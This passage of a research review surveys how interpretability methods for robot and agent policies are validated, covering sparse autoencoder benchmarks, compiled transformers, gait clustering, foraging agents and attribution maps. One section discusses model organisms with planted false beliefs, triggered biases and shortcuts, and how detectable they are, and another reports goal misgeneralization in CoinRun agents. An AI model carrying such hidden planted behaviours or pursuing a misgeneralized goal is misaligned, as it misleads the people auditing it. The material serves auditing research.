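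When all the true features were equally common, a top-k SAE found 99.9% of them. The other three types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features (one found 3 of the 3,200). The researchers then made some features much more common than others, as they tend to be in real networks. All four types now explained about 71% of the variance, but the top-k SAE found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%. Almost all the features they found were the most common ones.

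This is a worry for robot policies because rare events often matter most. A bowl might slip out of the gripper in only a few of several hundred episodes, and an SAE could reconstruct the activations well without having any feature for slipping. Grant and colleagues used top-k SAEs on robot policies. That type did best here, but it still missed more than half of the features in the harder setting.

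Finding the right direction may also not be enough. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether SAE directions that match true features have the effects one would expect. The test network squeezes 32 inputs into 8 numbers and then reconstructs them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each input is zero 95% of the time, and training puts more weight on some inputs than on others. The trained network drops the 10 least important inputs and packs the other 22 into the 8 dimensions. Each input's true direction is its column of $W$, so the right answer is known exactly.

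Bal trained SAEs with 128 directions on $h$ and matched each true feature to the SAE direction with the highest cosine similarity, ignoring the sign. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A match of at least 0.90 counted as a recovered feature. Bal then presented inputs in which only that feature was on, set the matched direction's activation to zero, and passed the result through the rest of the network. The score is

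$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{drop in the target's output}}{\text{mean absolute change in all other outputs}}$$

If the target's output drops by 0.5 while the others change by 0.005 on average, the specificity is 100. A value near 1 means the ablation changed the target and the other outputs about equally. A value of zero can mean either that the direction had no effect on the target or that it was never active. Bal therefore also recorded how often each direction was active over 500 inputs, and called a match inert if its direction was never active.

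The audit compared a good SAE, with 4 active directions at a time, to a deliberately poor one with 13. Bal later removed several sources of randomness from the code, retrained everything and repeated the audit.

| | Good SAE | Poor SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First run: true features recovered | 22 of 22 | 2 or 3 of 22 |
| First run: inert matches of any quality | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| Re-audit: true features recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
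| Re-audit: recovered but inert | 2 of 22 (9%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |
| Re-audit: median specificity | 133.8 | 68.3 |

The re-audit's 17% and 9% are better estimates than the figure in the paper's abstract, which reports that up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 bar were inert. That 77% is the 17 of 22 in the first run, and it includes poor matches. The results section identifies only one of the 17 as above the bar, and there could not have been many more, because only two or three features were recovered. The re-audit's estimates are still rough, because each comes from one training run, and the poor SAE went from recovering almost nothing to recovering most features when Bal retrained it.

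All five inert matches in the re-audit's two SAEs involved pairs of features that the network had stored as opposite directions, which works because the two features are rarely on at once. For one such pair, features 1 and 8, the good SAE learned a single direction. Since SAE activations cannot be negative, it fired every time feature 1 was on and never for feature 8. It still matched feature 8 with a cosine similarity of 0.9997 because the comparison ignored the sign. A signed comparison would have rejected all five matches, so the re-audit is evidence against unsigned matching more than against cosine similarity in general.

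Ablating the shared direction did nothing to feature 8's output, but steering the direction to a negative value raised that output with a specificity of 310. A researcher could therefore control feature 8 through a direction that is useless for monitoring it. Robot policies may well contain pairs like this, because many of the quantities they represent can be positive or negative. If a policy encodes "bowl to the left" and "bowl to the right" as opposite ends of one axis, an SAE feature may fire for only one side, and someone who ablates that feature may conclude that the policy ignores the bowl when it is on the other side.

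### Untrained networks and partly random SAEs

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any feature an SAE finds in it must come from the input data or the architecture. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. A second language model wrote a description of each SAE feature, then used the description to identify where in a text the feature was active. Features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones in the larger models, but the gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced each word's input vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

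The features did differ in how many words they responded to. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while in random models features at every depth responded to only one or a few particular words. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure and that a random network largely preserves it. If so, the SAE may describe the activations correctly, and the mistake is to assume that training produced the features.

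Heap and colleagues also cite an exception, a study of chess in which SAEs recovered considerably more structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They think chess differs from language because individual words carry meaning and appear rarely, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare on the board. Robot policies could resemble either case, depending on the feature. The bowl's colour and position are visible in the image, and a random network may preserve them. Whether the gripper is about to miss depends on how several objects and a movement relate to each other, and a random network is less likely to make that easy to read. Training an SAE on an untrained copy of ACT and scoring it against the same simulator labels would show which features fall into each group, and would take little compute.

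Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. They trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B but froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or let each decoder direction move only a limited distance. These partly random SAEs scored close to normal ones on how understandable their features were (0.87 against 0.90), how well single features predicted known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and targeted edits of the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

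In the third version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. This left room for a learned perpendicular component of up to 0.6, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Good scores for these SAEs may therefore partly reflect learning, but they still show that an SAE can do well on the usual measures with directions that stay close to their random starting values.

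### Programs compiled into weights

The synthetic tests have known features but hardly any computation. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) goes further with a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in a small language called RASP. Operations on single positions become feed-forward layers, and operations that combine positions become attention.

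One example program computes, at every position in a string, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the string "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Only two layers of the compiled transformer do anything. A feed-forward layer writes a 1 wherever the letter is "x" and a 0 elsewhere, and the next attention layer averages these numbers over all positions so far and writes the result into another coordinate.

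Even in this small network, a linear probe could suggest the wrong location for a computation. The input gives each letter its own coordinate, so the probe would detect "this letter is x" before the layer that is supposed to compute it. The running fraction is a better test, because a single position cannot hold it until attention has brought in information from the other positions.

Tracr's networks are unrealistically tidy. The compiler gives each variable its own coordinates, so there is no superposition for an SAE to separate. Lindner and colleagues therefore also trained a projection that compresses the variables into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary variables and stored less important ones in superposition.

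Compiled weights are regular enough that another network can learn to read them. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover the program from the weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of its answers behaved the same way as the original program. They count all of these behavioural matches as valid, but many were different programs from the original. This matters for interpretability because accepting them as correct is the same mistake as inferring a policy's algorithm from its movements.

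### Networks trained to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench* to provide networks with known circuits and ordinary-looking weights. Most of the weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero, so a method tuned on one may not work on a trained network. *InterpBench* contains 86 small transformers, of which 85 follow circuits from Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2.

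The method uses activation patching during training. Suppose a policy moves a hand half of the way to a marker, $a = 0.5\,(m - x)$, and the designer assigns the marker's position to one component of a new network. The hand is at 10 cm, and the marker is at 30 cm in run A and 40 cm in run B. When training copies that component's activation from run B into run A, the prescribed circuit would move the hand 15 cm, so training penalises any other output. This forces the component to encode the marker's position.

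Gupta and colleagues found that, after this kind of training alone, components outside the circuit often still affected the output. They therefore added a second penalty, which applies during training if copying components outside the circuit moves the output away from 10 cm. All 16 networks in their main evaluation passed both kinds of test on every validation example.

The benchmark ranked circuit-finding methods more clearly than earlier work had. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, beat a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). A fast gradient-based approximation did poorly, but a version that averages gradients over several intermediate points came close to ACDC. This is a useful warning about gradient attribution for robot policies, though the tests used short symbolic sequences and scored network components, not image regions.

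These networks have two limitations for testing SAEs. Gupta and colleagues left SAEs out because each network does only one task and has too few features to need superposition. The built-in ground truth is also coarse, since it specifies only which attention head or layer carries a variable, and training determines how that component represents it.

### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

When a network's features weren't built in by design, researchers can use labels to estimate good features and then check how close an SAE comes to them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) did this for GPT-2 Small in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They used sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, which the model should complete with "Mary". The mechanism was partly known because earlier researchers had reverse-engineered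 much of the circuit, which depends on the recipient's name, the giver's name and which name comes first.

The supervised direction for a recipient called Mary is a difference of averages:

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\,h \mid \text{recipient is Mary}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,h\,]$$

To change the recipient from Mary to Anna inside the model, one subtracts $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and adds $u_{\text{Anna}}$. Running the model on a sentence that contains Anna and patching in that activation gives the correct result for comparison. Makelov and colleagues counted how often the edit and the patch led to the same next word, then repeated the test with edits that changed at most two SAE features.

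Plain SAEs trained on these sentences kept most of the information the task needs but were markedly worse at the edits than the supervised directions. Newer types, especially top-k SAEs, came close to the supervised directions. Plain SAEs trained on general web text did even worse than those trained on the task's sentences. An SAE with random, frozen decoder directions also did much worse, so this test distinguished learned directions from random ones, which the broader scores in Korznikov and colleagues' study had failed to do. However, the top-k SAEs had an advantage because the researchers set them to three active features, knowing that the task has three relevant attributes.

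A simulator makes this benchmark easy to reproduce. Subtracting the overall average activation from the average with the bowl on the left gives a supervised direction for "bowl on the left". Resetting the simulator with the bowl moved and recording the activation gives the correct result of an edit. Choosing the attributes is harder, and the simulator's labels don't determine which to use. Makelov and colleagues took their attributes from a known circuit, and the other sets they tried worked no better.

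### No equivalent for control

There appears to be no benchmark like Tracr or InterpBench for control, meaning a public set of robot or game policies with built-in mechanisms and a score for recovering them. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) trains compact programs to imitate neural policies, then uses each program's running time and memory to measure how interpretable it is. This gives programs with known mechanisms but leaves the mechanisms of the original networks unknown. A Sokoban agent that researchers reverse-engineered comes closer, but they discovered its mechanism after training rather than building it in.

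InterpBench's training method does not seem to be limited to symbols. A researcher could write a short control law, such as "close the gripper when it is within 2 cm of the rim", assign its variables to parts of a small transformer and train the transformer on patched runs. Gupta and colleagues needed 1 to 8 hours on one graphics card for most of their networks. However, the second penalty only keeps unassigned components from affecting the output on inputs like those in training. After an intervention during a rollout, the arm may reach positions that training never covered, and there the policy may stop following its circuit. The researcher would have to check again that the policy follows the circuit in the states the arm reaches.

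### Agents with a known rule or shortcut

In most work on agents, researchers know the task rule or a flaw in the training data in advance, but not the network's mechanism. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the Game of Hidden Rules, in which an agent sorts nine objects into four buckets. One of two rules decides which bucket each shape belongs in, and no shape has the same bucket under both rules. The agent never sees the rule, only whether the game accepts each move, so a sensible agent tries one rule and switches if the game rejects the move. In the rollouts shown, a six-layer transformer did this without any change to its weights.

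Tan and colleagues trained an SAE on the activations from which the agent chooses its moves and scored it against eight concepts: the four shapes and the four buckets that the agent could select. For each concept, they took every SAE feature with a precision of at least 0.8 and measured how often at least one of them fired when the concept was present. This recall was 0.785 for shapes and 1.000 for buckets. However, combining many features also combined their errors, so when any of a bucket's features fired, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51% of the time on average.

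These scores are weaker evidence than they look. The chosen shape and bucket are parts of the agent's action, so the activations must contain them in some form just before the agent acts. The SAE was also trained partly to reconstruct the agent's action scores. None of the eight concepts is "rule 1 is active", the game's hidden variable, though some individual features hint at it. One fires when the agent opens an episode by sending a circle to bucket 1, which succeeds about half the time, as expected of a guess between two rules. But Tan and colleagues do not report ablating or steering any feature, so the study supports selectivity, the second of the four claims distinguished earlier. The game's rule and the agent's behaviour were known, but the agent's internal mechanism was not.

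*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a well-known example of a planted shortcut, in which a car's dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that learns from video of the road and dashboard can predict braking very well from the light, but will then fail to brake for a pedestrian, because the light is an effect of braking. De Haan et al. created the same problem in Atari games by drawing the player's previous action on the screen. The marker policy from the previous section has the same flaw, but its formula was written down, whereas for the trained networks only the opportunity for the shortcut and its effect on behaviour were known.

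Their proposed remedy does provide a little ground truth about the network's mechanism. They trained one network to work with many different subsets of its inputs, setting the excluded inputs to zero with a mask, and then looked for the subset that performed best. A policy that runs with the brake light masked cannot be using it, so an attribution method that still gives the light a lot of credit is wrong. This check doesn't require knowing what the network does with its remaining inputs. A robot policy could have the same kind of mask over an object or a joint sensor, as long as no other input reveals the same information.

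The best-known case in reinforcement learning is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. The usual summary, that the agent "learned to go right", describes its behaviour but doesn't identify the mechanism. The agent might move right whatever it sees, or it might look for the wall at the end of the level. An interpretability method that found either mechanism could be counted as agreeing with the known answer.

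### Whether planted behaviours are realistic

Tests that plant a behaviour in a language model rely on that behaviour being about as hard to find as one that arises naturally. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give a reason to doubt this. They took 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics, 20 of which they trained themselves, and averaged the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model over the first five tokens of unrelated web text. Adding this average to the fine-tuned model's activations made it produce text resembling its fine-tuning data, even when it was answering unrelated questions.

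An AI agent that could see these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models. The best agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with ten times as many questions. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Every training example was about the same topic, so the model learned to represent that topic all the time. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text removed most of the trace, though some models then learned the planted facts less well.

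Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They made 61 models with about 1 billion parameters, using seven methods to plant three harmless behaviours: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The methods included imitation of example conversations, training on documents that mention the behaviour, and training on pairs of better and worse answers. One version built the behaviour into the data for a stage of the model's original training. They adjusted the training so that, with a few exceptions, models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often.

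The models still differed greatly in how easily four interpretability methods could find the behaviour, and the ranking of training methods changed from one behaviour to the next. The version with the behaviour built into its original training was usually among the hardest to interpret. Models that had learned the behaviour only by imitating another model's answers were also hard to interpret on average. One method, which uses a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, was right 16.3% of the time for these models, compared with 41.1% for the directly trained ones. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, though the researchers checked this for only one behaviour. They also tried SAEs but left them out of the main results because they produced so little valid signal, so the study is more a test of model organisms than of SAEs.

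Wang and colleagues argue that a model organism should show the planted behaviour when, and only when, the trigger is present, keep the original model's general abilities, and produce natural-looking text and activations. When they re-examined 19 of the Lottery models, a method that reads likely words off the activations worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Damage from training can make a method look worse than it is, while the traces that Minder and colleagues found make methods look better. The relationship was inconsistent in Wang and colleagues' own medical models, where those with more of the original model's chat quality revealed less about a planted gender bias, but those with better medical accuracy revealed more about a planted racial bias.

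The studies also disagree about whether mixing in unrelated training data helps. Szablewski and colleagues used the ratio that had worked for Minder and colleagues. Across eight comparisons, the behaviour became harder to find in two, easier in two and no different in four. Wang and colleagues found that adding chat data made the models' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. They had more success scaling back the weight changes from fine-tuning. In one model, applying 80% of the change left the planted behaviour as frequent as before and brought the model closer to the original in other respects.

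The experimental controls apply directly to robot policies. Suppose researchers train an ACT policy to close its gripper early whenever a red cup is in view. They should measure how often it does so with and without the cup, and whether it completes ordinary episodes as often as a policy trained on unaltered demonstrations. They should also plant the behaviour in several ways, such as editing demonstrations, recording new ones and training a second policy to imitate the first, and match the rate of early closing across the resulting policies. If they can find the behaviour with an SAE in only one version, the result reflects the training method as much as the SAE.

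The effect sizes apply to robot policies only by analogy, because nobody has run these comparisons on them. Several of the methods in the Lottery study also produce words, which ACT does not. A policy that learns a single task from scratch has no original model to compare with, and all its demonstrations are about the same task, so narrow fine-tuning means something different for it. A VLA fine-tuned on a few hundred altered demonstrations is much closer to the language models in these studies. Comparing its activations with the original model's on unrelated scenes would be an easy first check for similar traces.

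## Activity patterns and attribution maps in running policies

Most policies that researchers want to understand have no built-in mechanism to check results against. Researchers look for patterns in recordings of the body, and sometimes the network, as the policy runs, or they map which parts of the camera image seem to drive the action. Both approaches often give plausible results. To know whether a result reveals anything about the network, researchers need to know what the same analysis would have shown for a network that worked differently.

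### Gait phases without hidden activations

Walking and running consist of repeated phases. In stance, a foot is on the ground and supports the body. In swing, it moves through the air towards its next contact. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) looked for such phases in HalfCheetah, a simulated robot with a torso, a front leg and a back leg that runs in a vertical plane. Its policy had two hidden layers of 256 units.

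They recorded five episodes of 1,000 steps and described each step by the 17 numbers that the policy receives, which are the torso's height, the angles of the torso and joints, and the matching velocities. An algorithm called UMAP then placed the steps on a plane, with similar steps close together, and a second algorithm grouped them into clusters. The researchers chose the number of clusters that made the next cluster easiest to predict from the current one, by minimising

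$$H = -\sum_i p_i \sum_j P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of steps in cluster $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the next step is in cluster $j$. $H$ is zero if every cluster always leads to the same next one.

This gave ten clusters. Pictures of the robot showed recognisable stages, such as the front leg landing, the body leaning back and the robot taking off. Nine of the clusters were each followed by one particular cluster more than 70% of the time. Cluster 5 was the exception: 276 of its 546 steps led back to cluster 0, and 244 led to cluster 6, the start of a longer cycle.

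Yasui and colleagues conclude that the policy "internally acquires a quasi-periodic phase structure". However, the 17 numbers they clustered describe the robot's body, not the policy's hidden activations, so the clusters describe how the robot moves.

In a follow-up, Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026), in *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, added the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2D, on which the first method had not found consistent phases. They now described each step by the state, the action, the next state and the next action. Actions come out of the network, but this analysis again used nothing from its hidden layers. To measure how regularly one phase followed another, they used

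$$C = \sum_i p_i\,(1-P_{ii})\,\max_{j\neq i}P_{ij}$$

Averaged over ten seeds, $C$ was 0.85 for HalfCheetah, 0.46 for Ant and 0.02 for Walker2D. With the first method, the scores were 0.78, 0.17 and 0.01. Walker2D's low score is hard to interpret because the formula penalises long phases as well as irregular ones. If a robot has an 85% chance of staying in its current phase at each step, and otherwise always moves to the same next phase, its phases come in a regular order and last about seven steps on average, but it scores only 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.02.

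### Why almost everything follows the gait

Clustering hidden activations would not have solved the problem. In a network without memory, the hidden activations are a function of the current observation, $h_t = f(s_t)$. If the body returns to the same state after $T$ steps, then

$$s_{t+T} = s_t \;\Rightarrow\; h_{t+T} = h_t$$

When a feedforward policy's input repeats with each stride, its activity does too, even if its weights are random. Real strides vary a little, so the repetition is only approximate, but any unit that responds to the body's movement will tend to follow the gait. A recurrent network also has memory, but its input still repeats with each stride. Activity that rises and falls with the gait is therefore expected from almost any controller and is little evidence that the policy represents gait phase.

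A simple baseline would be to cluster the activations of an untrained copy of the policy on the same observations. Neither study by Yasui and colleagues reports this baseline or a comparison with a different kind of controller, and the second compares its method only with that of the first. Yasui and colleagues note that each HalfCheetah phase lasts about one time step. The clusters therefore mostly correspond to successive time steps within a stride, and clustering any signal that repeats at the same rate could give a similar result.

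The branch at cluster 5 could be more informative, because from there the robot can enter either a longer or a shorter cycle. In the HalfCheetah study, Yasui and colleagues approximated the policy's actions in each phase by a sum of separate functions of the 17 inputs. The approximation explained 61% to 90% of the variance, depending on the phase. For steps that led to the longer cycle, it relied more on the torso's rotation speed, and the researchers infer that the policy uses this speed to switch between cycles.

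Physics could also explain the branch, since a body that rotates faster lands differently even if the policy sends the same commands to its joints. A researcher could test this by restarting the simulator from a state in cluster 5, changing only the rotation speed and replaying the original joint commands. If the robot still enters the longer cycle, the branch does not require the policy to change its commands.

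### Single neurons and decision trees

In an earlier paper, *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) looked inside the network by training a decision tree for each neuron in a small layer, which had ten neurons in the HalfCheetah policy. The tree predicts the neuron's activity from up to three yes-or-no tests of the body's state, such as whether the back thigh's angle is below a threshold. Each path through the tree describes a situation in which the neuron has a certain level of activity.

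One HalfCheetah neuron followed the gait, as the argument above predicts for almost any controller. Another seemed more specific. Wang, Xiao and colleagues linked one branch of its tree to a foot touching down too early and another to the body flipping forwards. They proposed monitoring such neurons to detect failures. As a check, they compared the reward for forward movement after steps in each branch with the reward after all other steps.

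| Average reward after | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Early touchdown" branch | 5.4 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| All steps outside that branch | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| "Forward flip" branch | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| All steps outside that branch | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 6.7 |

They attribute the low reward after an early touchdown to the foot braking the robot. A flip first carries the body forwards and then leaves it in a bad position to run. But forward speed also rises and falls within a normal stride, so a neuron active during only part of it could produce the same pattern.

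The tree settings are another reason for doubt. Each branch had to contain at least 10% of the recorded steps, so unless the robot tripped or flipped very often, most of the steps in these branches were ordinary running. The simulator records the torso's angle, so researchers could count how many steps in the "forward flip" branch came before a flip.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues also tested which neurons mattered in a policy that steers a simulated car from camera images. They removed each of eight neurons in turn and measured how much of the route the car covered without crashing. Two neurons mostly tracked the car's speed, and the car still covered 100% of the route without one and 97% without the other. A third neuron, whose activity the tree could not explain, was also unnecessary. Removing any of the remaining five cut the distance to 29% or less.

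The two speed neurons show that a neuron can track a real quantity without the policy needing that neuron. The policy may still need the car's speed, since each neuron may be a spare copy of the other, as in the larger-of-two policy.

### Effective rank and the gait cycle

Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Phase*, measured how a policy's actions respond to small changes in its input. They trained policies in simulation to walk with Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. The responses form a matrix called the Jacobian, $J$, whose entries give the change in each joint command per unit of change in each input. Its singular values $\sigma_i$ are the strengths of the policy's independent responses, and the effective rank is roughly the number of these responses that matter:

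$$\mathrm{erank}(J) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_k \sigma_k}$$

If three responses are equally strong, the effective rank is 3. If their shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 1.9. Spot's policy has 12 joint commands, so its effective rank can be at most 12.

Tommaselli and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over 64 states at a time, separately for what they call swing-dominant states, with at most one foot on the ground, and stance-dominant states, with at least three. They compared 15 policies that use ordinary feedforward networks with 15 that use SimBa networks, which normalise their inputs and have shortcut connections around groups of layers.

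Over all states, SimBa and the ordinary networks had almost the same effective rank, 9.77 and 9.85. But SimBa's effective rank was 1.36 higher in swing-dominant than in stance-dominant states, compared with a difference of 0.11 for the ordinary networks. Every SimBa policy had a larger difference than every ordinary one.

Of these four locomotion studies, this one comes closest to having a baseline for the body's rhythm. Both types of network control the same robot, so if the rhythm alone caused the difference between swing and stance, the ordinary networks should show it too. A regular gait also doesn't guarantee a difference by this measure. For a linear controller, $a = Kx$, the Jacobian is $K$ in every state, so the difference is zero however regularly the robot walks.

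The comparison still doesn't fully rule out the body as an explanation. Each policy produced its own states, so the robot may have walked differently under the two types of network. The stance group also includes robots that were told to stand still, so part of the difference may be between moving and standing. Computing both types' Jacobians on one shared set of walking states would address both problems.

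The result also depends on the units of the inputs. The main analysis scales each input by how much it typically varies. Without this scaling, the swing-stance difference is 0.30 for SimBa and −0.08 for the ordinary networks, and the gap between the two types of network is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.23).

It is unclear what the swing-stance difference means for walking. When Tommaselli and colleagues doubled the number of training passes over each batch of data, the ordinary networks also developed this difference but did not walk better. Across ten simulated policies, those with a higher overall rank tended to have less joint jitter (correlation −0.65). But the correlation was −0.10 among the ordinary networks and +0.40 among the SimBa networks, so the pattern across all ten may mostly reflect other differences between the two types.

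### ForageWorld

A walking policy can choose many of its actions from the current state of its body, but a foraging agent also has to remember where it has been. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built ForageWorld to study such an agent with methods from animal behaviour research and neuroscience.

ForageWorld is a grid of 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees a 9 by 11 window of it. The agent must find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food patches run out as the agent eats and slowly refill, so it has to leave and come back later. After each death it starts again in a new arena. It earns 0.5 points per step while its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and loses 0.2 of this for each one that falls below half.

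The agent is a recurrent network with 512 units, trained by reinforcement learning. It has no separate world model to predict what will happen next. In the main experiments, it was also trained to output its position relative to where it started.

In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) explain why they made the task resemble animal foraging. They argue that if the methods found patterns already known from animals, this would validate using the methods on artificial agents. They looked for loops of exploration followed by direct returns to food, choices between patches that depend on several factors, and signs of memory and planning in the network's activity.

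They found evidence of each. In a new arena, the agent explored in widening loops from its starting point and later moved mostly between patches it already knew. A regression on its choices, measured 50 steps before each meal, showed that it preferred patches it had visited recently and those where it had seen more cows, its food. It tended to avoid patches where it had met predators.

To test for memory and planning, Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained ridge regressions to predict the agent's past and future positions from its 512 hidden units. They fitted these probes on the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the rest. The probes predicted positions 50 to 100 steps into the past and future better than a baseline based on the agent's average displacement. Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret the predictions of future positions as evidence of planning.

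An agent's current position helps predict its future position even if the agent has no plan. Suppose the agent is 40 squares east of its starting point, and agents that far out are on average halfway back 100 steps later. A probe that reads only the current position can predict a move of 20 squares west, which would beat a guess based on average movement. The agent's second training task had taught it to store its current position. The hidden units would be evidence of planning only if they predicted the agent's future position better than its true current position, direction of travel and hunger do.

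The most useful control removed the second training task, the position task. The probes then did no better than the baseline, so they do not succeed on every recurrent network that forages in these arenas. The gait-clustering studies have no such control. The probes' failure also suggests that reward alone did not lead the network to store its position in a form these probes could read. Agents trained without the position task did worse in large arenas but not in small ones, so foraging in small arenas did not require position information that the probes could detect.

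Finding animal-like patterns is a weak test of the methods, because nobody knows the agent's mechanism, and animals that behave similarly may use a different mechanism. ForageWorld is a better test of decoding because the positions are recorded.

### Three maps of one camera frame

Attribution maps are meant to show only which parts of an image matter for an action. The three main kinds can differ for the same frame.

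Take a camera frame from just before a grasp, showing a bowl, its shadow, a plate and some empty table. Suppose the policy closes the gripper with strength

$$g = \min(1,\; b + s)$$

where $b$ is the evidence from the bowl's rim and $s$ is the evidence from its shadow. In this frame $b = 0.9$ and $s = 0.8$, so $g$ is at its maximum of 1. Suppose also that an early layer has copied both numbers into the grid cell over the plate, and that the output mostly reads them from there.

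| Part of the frame | Gradient of $g$ | Drop in $g$ when covered | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl's rim | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Shadow | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Plate | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Empty table | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The saliency map, which plots the gradient, is blank because $g$ is already at its maximum. The occlusion map shows a faint bowl and shadow because either one can almost replace the other. The attention map highlights the plate, whose own appearance has no effect on the grasp. Every number in the table is correct, but none of the maps shows that covering both the rim and the shadow would lower $g$ from 1 to 0 and leave the gripper open.

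### Testing the maps

Two older studies developed tests for saliency maps. In one of them, the 2018 study mentioned earlier, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and redrew the maps. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change in both cases.

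Randomising the weights changed the maps from plain gradients but hardly changed those from guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network. Adebayo and colleagues noted that a simple edge detector, which needs no trained network, can produce similar pictures. In robot simulations, the table often holds only a few objects with sharp outlines, so a map that merely traces edges will highlight the bowl and the gripper, the same objects a viewer expects the policy to respond to.

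A map can pass this test and still mislead, because the test shows only that the map depends on the network's weights. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) tested explanations people had drawn from saliency maps of agents playing Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to break a wall of bricks and can score quickly by opening a tunnel through it. Bright areas around the tunnel had led people to think that the agent had learned to aim for tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks and the tunnel, the bright areas did not reliably follow. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but don't confirm them.

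The same test would be easy to run on a simulated robot. If a policy is tracking the bowl, as its map suggests, moving only the bowl should shift both the bright area and the arm's path. If only the bright area moves, the map highlights something visible in the image that does not guide the arm.

Researchers can test attention maps with attention knockout, which blocks the flow of information between chosen positions in a transformer. Suppose an action position gives weights of 0.7 to the instruction, 0.2 to the bowl and 0.1 to the plate. Blocking the instruction sets its weight to zero, and the other two rise to 0.67 and 0.33 so that the weights still add up to 1. If the action stays the same, the direct route from the instruction was unnecessary. The instruction could still affect the action indirectly, because earlier layers may have copied it to the positions for the bowl or plate. If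 the action changes, the cause may be the blocked instruction or the extra weight on the bowl and plate.

*VLA-Trace* (Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied attention knockout to two VLAs, π0.5 and OpenVLA, and compared their internal representations across training checkpoints. According to Grant and colleagues, the study found that both models connect their actions to the visible scene but have trouble following instructions in detail. Knockout is better evidence for such a claim than an attention map because it changes what the network can use.

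### Covering part of ACT's view

Grant and colleagues ran an occlusion test on ACT in full rollouts. They divided the workspace into a grid and covered one cell in the camera image. Success fell from 100% to 10% on the cube-transfer task and from 78% to 20% on the insertion task, in which the two arms have to fit one part into another. The original rates come from 100 episodes per task and the masked rates from only 20, but drops this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

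The result shows that ACT's success depends on the image content in that cell. Because Grant and colleagues ran the robot, it also shows that the policy usually could not compensate for the change using other parts of the image or later observations. A saliency map of a single frame could not have established either finding.

But the test does not reveal what ACT computes from the cell. For example, one policy for picking up a cube might estimate the cube's position and move the gripper there, while another might only check whether the cube is on the left or right and then follow one of two memorised paths. Covering the cube would make both fail. Moving it 2 cm to the left, without crossing the middle, would distinguish them, because only the first policy's reach would shift with the cube.

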